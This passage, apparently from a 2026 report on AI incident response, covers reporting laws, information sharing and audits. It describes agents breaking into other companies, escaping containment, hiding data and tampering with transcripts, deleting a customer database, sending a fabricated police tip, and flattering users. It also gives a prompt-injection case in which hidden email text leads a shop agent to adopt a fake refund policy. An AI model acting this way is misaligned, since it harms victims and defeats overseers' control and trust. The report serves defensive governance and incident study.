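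SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its individual moves were not. It recommends familiar defences, including least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of the accounts that software uses.

### Comparing the times

The times below come from the accounts above. Several are missing because nobody has published them.

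| Case | Who detected it | Start to detection | Containment | Start to notice | Return to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users and OpenAI | About 2 days | Partial fix the same night, rollback about 2 days later | About 4 days | Previous version after about 4 days |
| Replit deletion | The customer | Unpublished | Unpublished | The customer already knew | Customer restored the data |
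| Hugging Face, as victim | Its own monitoring | Less than 58 hours | Within 58 hours of the start | 5 days, by public disclosure | Unpublished |
| OpenAI, as operator in the same breach | Its own monitoring, then the victim's records | 8 days to an alert, 9 to the connection | Began 5.5 hours after the alert, last model version found after 10 days | 9 days | Research model still withdrawn in August |
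| Anthropic's earliest breach | A review of old records | At least 82 days | Unpublished | At least 91 days to public disclosure | Unpublished |
| Medicare portal | Unpublished | At most 84 days | Unpublished | 84 days | Unpublished |

*M-Trends 2025*, from the security company Mandiant, reports a median dwell time of 11 days for the conventional intrusions it investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when the victim detected the intrusion itself and 26 days when an outsider reported it. Hugging Face was much faster than the overall median, and OpenAI was slightly faster at eight days. Anthropic was far slower at 82 days, although many conventional intrusions also last much longer than the median.

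Days may be the wrong unit for measuring response time against an attacker this fast. Noze's daily counts of reconstructed actions add up to about 12,700 for 11 to 13 July. A person entering one command a minute would need about 212 hours, or more than five working weeks, to enter that many. Hugging Face responded quickly by the standards of human attacks, but the agents had gained administrator access to several clusters well before the response ended. When the attacker is an agent, a team should also measure what it did before containment.

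These cases are also a selected sample. Incidents that a company contained within minutes rarely become public, which makes responses look slower than they are. Incidents that nobody noticed rarely become public either, which makes responses look faster. Mandiant's figure has similar gaps because it covers only intrusions serious enough that someone hired investigators.

Disclosure also depends on the companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. OpenAI and Anthropic appear often here partly because they published detailed accounts of their failures. A company not mentioned may have had fewer incidents or may not have searched its records.

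## Who must be told about an AI incident, and how do others learn from it?

Anthropic searched its old test records only after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Without that disclosure, two of the organisations that Claude had broken into might never have learned of the break-ins. In conventional incident response, the team finishes by reviewing what went wrong, telling the people affected and sharing what could help others. Some of this work is voluntary, but several laws set deadlines for parts of it.

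### Reviews without blame

Many companies hold a blameless review after an incident, which assumes that people did what seemed sensible with the information they had. The shop would learn more by asking why the agent could save a new refund policy on a customer's word than by concluding that the developer should have been more careful, which changes nothing about the agent. People who expect punishment may also leave out details that the review needs.

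OpenAI decided on 27 June to let its tests continue. Naming the person who advised this would have explained little, because the company had no clear rule on who should stop a run. It has since written one.

A review of an agent's failure can stop too early if it concludes that "the model made a mistake", just as it can when it blames an employee. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan in which investigators trace a failure through the system (such as its training data), its context (such as prompt injections and access to tools) and errors of reasoning (such as misreading a request). In the case of the 14 improper refunds, the model mistook a customer's text for company policy. But any email could also change the agent's memory, and the refund tool had no nightly limit. The shop can fix both of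 these problems itself.

The last step in Microsoft's *Incident Response Workflow* for AI agents includes updating policies and adding regression tests. The shop could keep the hidden paragraph as a test for every new model version.

### Telling the victims

Under practice 8 of the October 2026 guidance, "Coordinate with Affected Parties", operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited. According to National Law Review, this includes organisations whose systems were only a route to the final target. Operators should also give the victims' incident responders timelines and transcripts.

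Victims can often act before anyone understands the whole incident. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, only Hugging Face could cancel them. Transcripts may show what data an agent took before disguising it, as the agents did at Hugging Face.

Notice has often been slow, as in the Medicare case, where it took 84 days. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and this went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The TechRadar article advises companies to put notification terms in their contracts with agent vendors and to make sure AI companies can find the right contact. A victim with no contract has to rely on a published security address, and someone has to read what arrives there, as CISA's nine unanswered emails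 showed.

### Legal deadlines

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
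| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Maker of a digital product | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | EU cybersecurity agency and a national response team | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report later | 11 September 2026 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Organisation responsible for personal data | Personal data breach | Data protection authority | 72 hours | May 2018 |
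| California SB 53 | Frontier AI developer | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier AI developer | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| US critical-infrastructure reporting act (2022) | Covered infrastructure operator | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 after a ransom payment | Effective date of CISA's final rule |

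These deadlines, except the one for ransom payments, start when a company learns of an incident, so a company can take 82 days to notice a breach without missing them. The laws can shorten the time between detection and reporting, but a company that never searches its records may never find an incident to report.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has two days to report infrastructure disruption, ten to report a death and 15 to report most other incidents. Infor.pl's *AI popełniła poważny błąd* explains that the provider must report once a causal link is reasonably likely. While investigating, the provider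 may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has told the authorities.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* links serious-incident reporting to this grace period.

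The delay could last longer for some systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act will cover operators of high-risk systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the new date. A hiring agent launched in 2026 might therefore stay outside Article 73 for years, unless its updates count as a significant change. Auditors have the same difficulty deciding which changes are material enough to suspend a certificate.

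Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. Providers of high-risk systems in this group must report serious incidents directly to that office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, whether or not anyone uses them in a high-risk system. A voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to demonstrate compliance, turns "without undue delay" into deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The shop's agent is not a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not require anyone to report an electrocution caused by its kettle advice, but the model's provider might still have to report it under Article 55.

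The data protection rule is the most important one for the shop. The shop's investigation found 40 database lookups that it can't explain from the agent's records. If the shop concludes that somebody has probably taken customers' data, it has 72 hours to notify the authority, unless harm to those customers is unlikely. It may not know the cause by then, but the law allows it to send the details in stages.

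The Cyber Resilience Act also requires reporting in stages. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) states that the final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available. If attackers exploited a flaw in a commercial harness, the harness's maker, not the shop, would have to report it.

New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, but it gives developers 72 hours to report one instead of California's 15 days, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the final deal. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would set the same deadline for large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents.

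### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

State law probably didn't require it, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach caused nothing of the kind. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, under three conditions:

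- The model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task.
- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition, because ExploitGym tests hacking skills but nobody designed it to elicit an attack on a real company.
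- The behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. They consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

The law requires all three at once. If each had an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be about 34%.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Wijk and colleagues later found tampering in the transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception but does little to settle the question of catastrophic risk.

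Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that a developer often has to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the model was deceptive or the risk has grown, although reports are meant to bring such information to light. They would instead require developers to report events likely to change what governments or the public believe about the risks, which could include unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards, even in unreleased models. This rule would clearly cover the breach, but companies would have to guess what a regulator would find informative, so Arnold and Llerena would give an agency the power to refine the scope. They also want fuller reports, because the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

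European law may have been stricter. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the breach reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026) is more doubtful in the title *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The breach involved no high-risk system, so the relevant duty would be the one for general-purpose models. It seems open to dispute whether the intrusion did one of the kinds of harm the Act lists, and how the Act treats an unreleased model.

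*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much lower threshold. Before releasing a frontier system, a provider would write a "national security case" explaining why it is safe. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, which the provider would have to report to the government within 24 hours. If OpenAI had claimed that its test agents could not reach the internet, it would have had to report the access its staff noticed on 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach. But the proposal requires a case only before public release, so the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack might not have had one.

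### Reporting and information sharing

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes three activities in its slides for NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, which the shop joins if it sends the hidden paragraph to other shops. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a qualifying incident, such as the shop's notice to the data protection authority. Incident response is the work of containing and repairing the incident, such as disabling the refund tool.

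The forum warns that a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond. OpenAI could have reported the 27 June alert within the hour and still let the tests continue. The forum also advises against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a reporting duty. Such schemes could well make companies share less, but the forum's members have an interest in this advice because they would be among the companies required to report.

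It also advises against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, which seems to conflict with a 24-hour rule. Staged reports largely resolve this. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where fast reporting would interfere with the response, companies send a simple notice first and a full account once the incident is over. They would also let companies report less urgent events periodically and in anonymised form.

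Practice 9, "Notify Government", separates legally required reports from voluntary ones. An operator first meets its legal duties, including any to CISA and law enforcement. It then voluntarily sends details of control incidents and near-misses to the super intelligence centres at NIST and the NSA. National Law Review says these voluntary reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions, not just describe the systems it compromised. This should make them more useful to other developers than an ordinary breach notice.

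CISA already had a voluntary reporting channel. Its AI cybersecurity collaboration playbook, published in January 2025, describes what information AI companies and their customers should send the agency about incidents and vulnerabilities, and how the agency may share it. According to Nelson, the playbook uses the same working definition as NIST, in which the AI system is the victim or target. It is therefore better suited to reports of a poisoned memory than to reports of an agent deleting a database unprompted.

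### Response teams, sharing centres and numbered records

Conventional security has institutions through which companies could learn from each other's incidents. The global network of incident response teams should work for AI with little change. A team that finds one of its agents in a foreign government's system mostly needs to reach the right person quickly, and the network provides those contacts.

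Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Banks, for example, use theirs to warn each other about attacks and exchange indicators such as malicious internet addresses. Other shops could likewise use the addresses behind the 14 fraudulent emails. The wording of the hidden paragraph is a weaker indicator because the attacker can rewrite it in seconds. An ISAC would also need to share reports of failures that involve no attacker, such as the kettle advice. Such failures fall outside its usual work.

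The US government mostly wants to extend existing institutions. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the national AI Action Plan's call to incorporate AI into "existing incident response doctrine". The plan also proposed an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) for AI. MeriTalk reports that NIST intends to set up a community of interest where organisations can exchange lessons from incidents.

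Numbered vulnerability records are harder to adapt to AI. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue, numbers each known software flaw and lists the affected products and versions. A company can compare these with its inventory and install the patch. This method also works for some flaws in AI products. In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let attackers extract data with a crafted email, and repaired the service itself.

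A record that lists affected and fixed versions is poorly suited to a model failure that occurs in only some runs. The same hidden text might work in 30 of 100 runs in the shop's harness and in two of 100 in another company's, so a list of affected model versions would mislead both. If retraining only makes the failure rarer, no version can clearly be marked as fixed.

A better record would contain a repeatable test, the model version, the harness settings, and the number of runs and failures. Another company could then run the test on its own agent.

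### Open problems in learning from incidents

Even a complete set of reports would be hard to learn from without agreement on what counts as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed how AI incidents are defined, categorized, monitored, reported and analyzed, and found inconsistencies throughout. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. The shop's failed deletion would therefore count in the database but not under the OECD's definition.

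It is also unclear where one incident ends and another begins. The 14 fraudulent emails might be one incident or 14. If a model update caused the same dangerous kettle advice at 300 shops, a database could record one incident or 300. A change in the counting rule could therefore look like a sudden rise in harm.

Classifying incidents is less of a problem. Some schemes sort them by cause and others by harm, and Sidhu and colleagues think several can usefully coexist because they help answer different questions. But categories based on technology can become outdated. A scheme from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

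Reporting forms also differ. The European Commission asks little about causes at first and leaves firm conclusions for the final report, while the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology want detailed causes from the start. The Commission's approach suits agents better, since responders often learn the cause late. However, its template includes a field for the incident's "end date" without defining the term. For the shop, this could be 02:05, when the developer disabled the refund tool, or the day the last affected customer received a corrected order.

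Companies cannot supply all the necessary information. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, but they found little work on helping the public file useful reports. AI also has no widely adopted system for collecting near-misses. In aviation, US pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. TechRadar urges deployers to publish near-misses because only they can see the effects of an agent's request, while the AI company can see the request itself.

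Sidhu and colleagues offer monitoring guidelines and a reporting template as starting points. A common template would make reports easier to compare, but it wouldn't establish who has to file them or ensure that anyone reads them. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict states from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI.

### Disclosure and imitators

Publishing an account of an incident may help someone repeat it. Anyone who read the hidden paragraph that fooled the shop's agent could paste its few lines into an email to another shop. With ordinary software, researchers usually give the maker time, often 90 days, to release a patch before they publish. A model's tendency to follow instructions in emails may never disappear completely, so waiting for a full fix could mean never publishing.

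Secrecy has risks too, because the original attacker already knows the method and can use it on businesses that have had no warning. Disclosure can also lead directly to discoveries elsewhere, as OpenAI's did at Anthropic. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge the danger of publishing harmful details, but they value the questions that outside experts raised about the Hugging Face breach. None of the incidents described here is known to have inspired an imitator, although tracing an attack to a published report would be hard.

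The shop can usually publish what it learned without publishing the exact attack. It could say that an attacker hid instructions in emails, that its agent saved them as policy, and that removing invisible text and blocking emails from changing the agent's memory would have stopped this version of the attack. It could share the exact hidden text with the model's provider and with response teams that want to test their own agents. If the attack depended on an unpatched flaw in widely used software, the shop should tell the software's maker first.

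The Vanguard USA reports that Practice 10, "Share Information Publicly", calls for disclosure as early as feasible where appropriate. A company could use the phrase "where appropriate" to hide an embarrassing mistake by citing a security concern. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent, which makes hiding mistakes tempting. A company could limit that temptation by recording the specific risk behind each detail it withholds and a date for reconsidering the decision.

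## Can incident response replace periodic audits?

NIST's 2012 guide and the October 2026 practices both keep audits. Still, there is a serious case for spending audit money on responders instead, because a yearly audit might add little at a company that already detects incidents quickly, repairs the cause and learns from each one.

### The case for replacement

An auditor's conclusion about an AI agent can go out of date within weeks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so about three new models may appear between annual audits. Threats also change quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work, and an auditor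 who had ranked the company's risks in August would have had to rank them again.

Responders can also act on a failure that no one predicted. Auditors work from criteria, and probably no one would think to write one against agents using a package store as a message board. OpenAI had no test for flattery either, but it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o about four days after release.

Incident response and periodic audits compete for the same people's time. Auditors need interviews, documents and demonstrations, mostly from the engineers who would otherwise be improving the system. Gomez and colleagues warn that overly frequent audits lead to "assurance fatigue". If a shop's only developer spends two weeks preparing for an audit, nobody builds the nightly refund cap during that time.

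The obvious objection to replacing audits with incident response is that a company can learn from an incident only after it has happened, and often after it has harmed a customer or a stranger.

### Harm that responders cannot undo

If the shop's agent emails a customer's address to her stalker, switching the agent off a minute later does not help her, and even an automatic response like AIR would be too late.

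Supporters of replacement can answer that good responders prepare for irreversible harm by removing access the agent doesn't need, requiring approval for actions that can't be undone, and building in delays, like the one that let the payment company hold the 14 improper refunds. These are good precautions, but somebody has to confirm that they work before the agent goes live. If the responders test each one against a written list and record the result, they have carried out a small audit. The disagreement is then about who should do the checking and when. For irreversible harm, a check before launch and after each change is more useful than an annual one.

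### Incidents that nobody detects

A response team can't contain an incident it doesn't know about. The fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Anthropic's earliest known breach went undetected for at least 82. In a 2026 survey by ServiceNow, a company that sells software for controlling agents, 29% of security teams had found agents in production that nobody had registered. Without waiting for an alarm, an auditor could look for such agents by comparing the agent inventory with cloud bills and with the payment company's list of active keys.

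Responders could make the same comparison, and they can search old records as well as any auditor. Anthropic found its three breaches by searching old records, but only after OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look. With a fixed schedule, somebody looks even when no news prompts it. Auditors can miss things too, as Heartland's did for years, but a scheduled search is still worth having, whoever carries it out.

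### Reviewing one's own failures

A company that investigates its own incident decides how far back to look, how severe the incident was and what caused it, and all of these decisions affect its reputation. Gomez and colleagues note that outsiders may see even a separate internal audit team as "marking one's own homework". Incident responders are less independent than such a team because they may be reviewing their own decisions.

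Without the outside investigators, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of its agents' goals in the Hugging Face breach.

Auditors have conflicts of interest too, since the company they examine usually chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Auditors disclose their financial ties to the company.
- Standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.
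- People wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction.
- A separate body inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

The model for that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. None of this exists yet for AI auditing, so an outside auditor is only somewhat more independent than an internal one. Outsiders also know less about how the systems work, and the company may be unwilling to show them its most sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company who reports to the board and brings in outside specialists for particular reviews.

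### Assurance before anything fails

A bank buying an agent has to choose a vendor before it knows how that vendor handles a serious incident. If the vendor has no incidents on record, its agent may be safe, or its monitoring may be poor. For rare disasters, even an accurate record doesn't help much. A company with a 5% chance of a disaster each year has about a 77% chance of getting through five years without one. Examining the agent's permissions could reveal the danger in the first week.

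The security assurance buyers receive is often out of date. Mondaq's *Rethinking Risk Assessments For Tech Transactions And Mergers And Acquisitions* says buyers routinely accept SOC 2 reports and penetration test summaries that may be months or years old when the deal closes. Drawing on NIST guidance from June 2026, it suggests asking whether the vendor keeps a current inventory, documents where data goes, names an owner for each control and tracks changes.

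A vendor could also offer its response times and the results of its latest drill. These would be more recent than last year's certificate, but the buyer would have to take the vendor's word for them. In the ServiceNow survey, 76% of organisations said they had a complete, current map of every agent's access, while only 19% could see more than 90% of their agents in real time. Both figures could be correct, because a map of permissions is different from live monitoring, but a careful buyer would want someone independent to check the map.

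### A simple loss model

Much of the disagreement comes down to when the harm occurs. A basic model separates the harm an incident does at once from the harm that builds up until someone contains it:

yearly loss = incidents × (immediate harm + hourly harm × hours until containment)

Suppose a company has four incidents a year, each causing $1,000 of harm an hour for 72 hours. It could invest in faster response, which would shorten each incident to four hours, or in an audit, which would halve the number of incidents. All these figures are illustrative.

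| | Immediate harm of $10,000 | Immediate harm of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $328,000 | $4,288,000 |
| Faster response | $56,000 | $4,016,000 |
| Audit | $164,000 | $2,144,000 |
| Both | $28,000 | $2,008,000 |

The audit removes half of the loss whether the immediate harm is small or large. Faster response removes 83% of the loss when the immediate harm is small, but only about 6% when it is large. The two investments are equally good when the immediate harm is $64,000 per incident.

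Nobody knows whether an audit would halve the number of incidents, so it is more useful to calculate what share of incidents it would have to prevent to match faster response. That share is 83% in the first column but only about 6% in the second, which even a mediocre audit might achieve.

Each investment also makes the other less valuable. With slow response, the audit in the first column saves $164,000. If the company can already contain incidents in four hours, the audit saves only another $28,000.

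The table leaves out what each investment costs. The cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' scheme, at $300,000 to $600,000, would cost more than it saves in the first column and far less than it saves in the second. Response is also expensive, because keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time staff, before holidays. The shop can afford neither the audit nor the staff, so it relies on a developer on call and a cap in code.

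The model also assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate, which is often wrong. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Models And Cybersecurity Readiness* cites a report by Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on more than 750 major incidents. In the fastest cases, attackers went from first access to stealing data in 72 minutes. If they had everything they wanted by then, containing them after four hours would prevent none of the loss, and all of it would count as immediate harm.

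The hours in the model run from the start of the incident, so they include the time before anyone notices it. Suppose the company contains three of its four incidents within four hours, but the fourth does harm undetected for 82 days. At the smaller figure for immediate harm, the three incidents cost $42,000 altogether and the fourth costs about $1.98 million. An audit or a scheduled search that found the fourth a month earlier would save $720,000, far more than any further improvement in handling the other three could save.

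The model treats audits and incident response as separate investments, but they overlap. An auditor who gets a key's permissions reduced may also lower the hourly harm, and a good review after an incident can prevent the next one. If the company counts only its own losses, it also leaves out harm to outsiders and will probably spend too little on both audits and response. In the July breach, for example, OpenAI's loss was separate from Hugging Face's.

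### Does better response reduce losses?

Time clearly matters within a single incident, as it did in the hours after OpenAI's alert on 19 July, but it is harder to show that companies with good response teams lose less over a year.

The usual evidence comes from studies that compare the average cost of a breach at companies with and without features such as a tested response plan. In the best-known study, published by IBM, breaches have generally cost less at companies with tested plans. IBM sells incident response services, so it has an interest in this result. The bigger problem is that companies with tested plans probably also have better backups and more security staff, which could account for the difference.

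Better detection can also lower the average recorded cost of an incident without preventing any loss. Suppose two companies each suffer one breach costing $1 million and nine incidents costing $10,000 each. One company notices only the large breach, so its average is $1 million. The other notices all ten, so its average is $109,000. The second company appears about nine times better at limiting damage, but both lost $1.09 million. A fairer study would compare total losses at similar companies before and after some of them built a response team, though it would still have to account for losses that nobody noticed.

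ServiceNow's survey has similar limitations. It covered more than 3,700 senior security and technology managers in 20 countries, nearly all at companies with annual revenue of at least $250 million. Nine in ten organisations reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and 36% of those, or about a third of everyone surveyed, had contained it in under 24 hours.

These are managers' own reports, and ServiceNow used them to promote a product that includes a kill switch for agents. Its announcement doesn't define an incident or specify when the 24 hours begin. The wording of the question may matter a lot. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* mentions a survey by the security firm Salt Labs in which only about half of respondents had seen an agent do something unintended or unauthorised. ServiceNow's announcement also gives no figures on losses,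 so it can't show that the faster companies lost less.

The survey suggests that containing an incident within four hours is an ambitious target for most large companies. Two-thirds of the organisations could not act automatically when an agent behaved abnormally, so a person had to step in. If the company in the model took 24 hours per incident instead of four, its loss in the first column would be $136,000, only slightly less than with the audit.

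Some experts doubt that incident response can keep up with AI systems. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in a talk that "traditional incident response no longer scales" because an AI system may have made thousands of decisions before anyone investigates, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. The large retailer's agents, which take a million actions a day, would take thousands within a few minutes. NIST's report on its May workshop similarly warns that conventional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" for AI, according to MeriTalk.

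Both are expert judgements, not measurements, and Gartner sells advice on such problems. Porter's remedies are mostly forms of incident response: new playbooks, escalation rules agreed in advance, clear procedures for restoring systems, better logs and regular exercises. He objects to response that waits for a person to investigate. He also thinks oversight of AI cannot be periodic, so his argument doesn't support annual audits.

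### Audits after an incident

Gomez and colleagues describe two ways an incident can determine when an audit happens. The first is an ad hoc review, a single, narrow audit that begins when something unexpected happens, such as a safety incident, a gap in monitoring or a release without the required approvals. It takes six to eight weeks and offers only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the "reasonable assurance" of a full audit, which gathers more evidence. The second is to audit the affected area every three or six months for a while after a serious incident, to check that the fix still works as the models change.

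OpenAI could have used both incident response and an outside audit in July 2026, when its agents escaped again a day after it resumed the cyber tests. An outsider with a narrow brief might have asked what evidence showed that the rebuilt package store was sealed. But a six-week review would have lasted until mid-August, and few companies would keep a service closed that long. A practical compromise is for someone who didn't make the repair to run a one-day containment test before the restart. The longer review can then continue while the system runs under tighter limits.

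A review can also interfere with the response. Gomez and colleagues point out that unplanned reviews burden teams already busy with the incident. Auditors should therefore ask immediately for evidence to be preserved, but leave most interviews until after containment.

Incident-triggered audits share the main weakness of incident response, which is that they depend on someone detecting the incident. They also give managers a reason to classify incidents as minor. If a severity score of 4 triggers an audit and a 3 doesn't, managers will rate many incidents 3. The company could have someone outside the response team set the final score, and have auditors review a random sample of the lower-rated incidents.

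### Auditing the responders

Periodic audits work much better for the incident response function than for the agent. Gomez and colleagues divide audits of an AI company into three levels and compare how quickly the conclusions at each level go out of date.

| Level | What the auditor examines | How quickly the conclusion dates | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Behaviour, dangerous abilities, filters | Quickly | How often does a hidden instruction work? |
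| System | Access, logs, monitoring, incident response | Moderately | Does the refund alarm reach the person on call? |
| Governance | Who decides, who oversees, how problems reach them | Slowly | Who may take the order database offline? |

The shop might change its model three times a year but keep the same on-call developer, alarm and off switch, so a finding that the alarm works could remain useful for months.

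The auditor needs to test the response in practice as well as read the plan. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written incident-response policies. It still failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited. Gomez and colleagues use the case to show that sound paperwork can hide failing controls.

At the shop, an auditor could spend a day on four tests:

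- Set off the refund alarm at night without warning, and time how long it takes to disable the tool.
- Ask the developer to cancel the payment key, using only the written steps.
- Restore the order database to a spare server from last night's backup.
- Pick 20 closed alarms at random and check why someone dismissed each one.

At OpenAI, the last test might have uncovered the 27 June alert and the advice to let the tests continue. The auditor could then have asked who had the authority to stop the tests and what evidence that person would need.

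If Saul is right that the best responders are the ones who prepared, an auditor can identify many slow responders before an incident by looking for missing inventories and untested containment steps.

This kind of audit can show that the shop would notice and stop a run of improper refunds, but not how often an attacker will manage to start one. Someone still has to test the agent itself and repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

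### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has continuing access inside an AI company. This arrangement is meant to combine an auditor's independence with a responder's speed. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI could have seen the alert on 27 June and objected that day to the decision to continue, whereas Wijk and colleagues could begin only after the breach.

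Existing arrangements give outsiders narrower access. Gomez and colleagues write that OpenAI let Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, read the internal reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions rather than the underlying evidence. Such limits protect secrets, including model weights that a thief could misuse. But an evaluator who sees only what the company selects could miss what the company's own staff miss.

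Continuing access creates a different risk, because someone who sits with a team for a year may come to share its assumptions or hesitate to publish a finding that could end the arrangement. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would a contract that lets them go directly to the board and publish their conclusions after removing genuine secrets. The company should also settle in advance whether an evaluator can pause a test or only recommend a pause, since a recommendation might have changed nothing on 27 June.

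There is little evidence so far on how well embedding works, and it is practical only for large developers. The shop could benefit indirectly if its provider's evaluators published their findings on the model it rents, but those evaluators would know nothing about the shop's own tools and keys.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly added audits to incident reporting instead of choosing between them. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires annual independent audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. Annual audits are frequent enough to check who can stop a test and whether staff rehearse stopping one, but too infrequent to judge the models themselves if new ones keep appearing about every 110 days.

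The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves companies more choice. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign it must make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risks. The code doesn't specify who carries out the work, so a company could use its own auditors, outsiders or both.

The October 2026 practices, the main US guidance on responding to control incidents, are voluntary. The Vanguard USA reports that the external audits they recommend extend to incident detection, so companies that follow them would let outsiders audit part of their incident response. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If courts and insurers use them that way, a developer that skipped outside review could struggle to defend that decision after an incident.

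These rules mainly apply to companies that build or test powerful models. They don't require the shop to hire an auditor, so it will get an independent check of its refund cap only if the owner wants one or an insurer or business partner insists.
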